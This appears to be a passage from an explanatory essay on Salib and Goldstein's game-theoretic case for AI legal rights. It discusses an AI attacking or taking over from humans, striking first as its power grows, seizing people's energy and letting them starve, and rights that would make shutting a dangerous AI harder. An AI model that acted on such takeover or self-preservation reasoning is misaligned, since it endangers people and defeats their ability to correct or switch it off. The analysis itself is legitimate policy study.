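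Salib and Goldstein represent this situation with illustrative payoffs. An attack by humans includes switching the AI off.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI gets 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI gets 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and receive 1,000 each, though each would have received 3,000 if both had kept the peace.

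The two sides could sign a contract not to attack, but after a successful takeover there would be no court left to enforce it. A right not to be deleted would also be unreliable. People would lose something every time they respected it, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it when it became inconvenient.

Ordinary trade is different because both sides gain. An AI might give people a cure for a deadly cancer in return for computing power to use as it liked, and a court could enforce an agreement that small. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has more than the 5,000 it could have won with a surprise attack, and they can keep trading. People would receive medical benefits while they could still refuse to deal with the AI.

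Peace is still not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein think giving an AI legal rights would help by showing it that people intend to trade. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it from smaller offences.

The model leaves out any preference for getting things sooner. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally mean only that more trades were needed, but more trades would not always be enough. If each trade carried a one in a thousand chance that the other side would then end the arrangement, each side could expect only about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total. Attacking would look better, no matter how long trading could in principle continue. The real numbers could be much more favourable, since an economy has billions of trades, but both sides have to believe that the arrangement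 will last.

### Keeping promises once power shifts

That belief is hard to sustain if one side is growing stronger. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both should prefer a peaceful deal that gives them more.

Now suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent. It could then expect 72 per cent from a war and humans only 8 per cent. Humans who foresaw this might attack while they could still expect 40 per cent, even if the AI sincerely promised to keep the present terms. Expecting that attack, the AI might strike first. Political scientists call this a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power.

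Salib and Goldstein reply that trade makes the total to be shared larger. In the example, people would be better off with 8 per cent of an economy more than five times as large than with 40 per cent of today's, so even the weaker side could gain by keeping the peace. They would also deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, because each of these rights could shift power quickly. But these limits work only if people can enforce them, which becomes harder as AI grows stronger.

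The AI must also keep wanting what people can offer, which would have to be their work once it has bought the resources it wants. Salib and Goldstein argue that it might want their work even if it were better than people at every job. Computer chips may be so valuable to it that it would rather hire people to maintain its machines than use chips to run robots. This argument relies on people not needing chips to live. If the AI instead lacked energy, which people do need, it would do better to take their supply and let them starve.

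AIs might have another reason to leave human property alone. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that secure property rights would also protect AIs from one another. An AI that robbed people might fear that stronger AIs would rob it next. But the AIs could agree to respect one another's property and divide up everyone else's, as human conquerors have often done.

Rights could also make it harder to shut down a dangerous AI. *Against Coercion*, for example, would give an AI ownership of the computing resources it needs to exist. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that governments could combine rights with a fair legal procedure for shutting an AI down, and that this would be at least as safe as treating the AI as property. A procedure that took months would be little use against an AI that could take control in days, so officials would need the power to shut it down first and hold the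 hearing afterwards.

Bargaining works only while both sides have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI that could reliably overpower humanity may need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. People can trade with an AI before it reaches that point, but they cannot make it keep its promises once it does.
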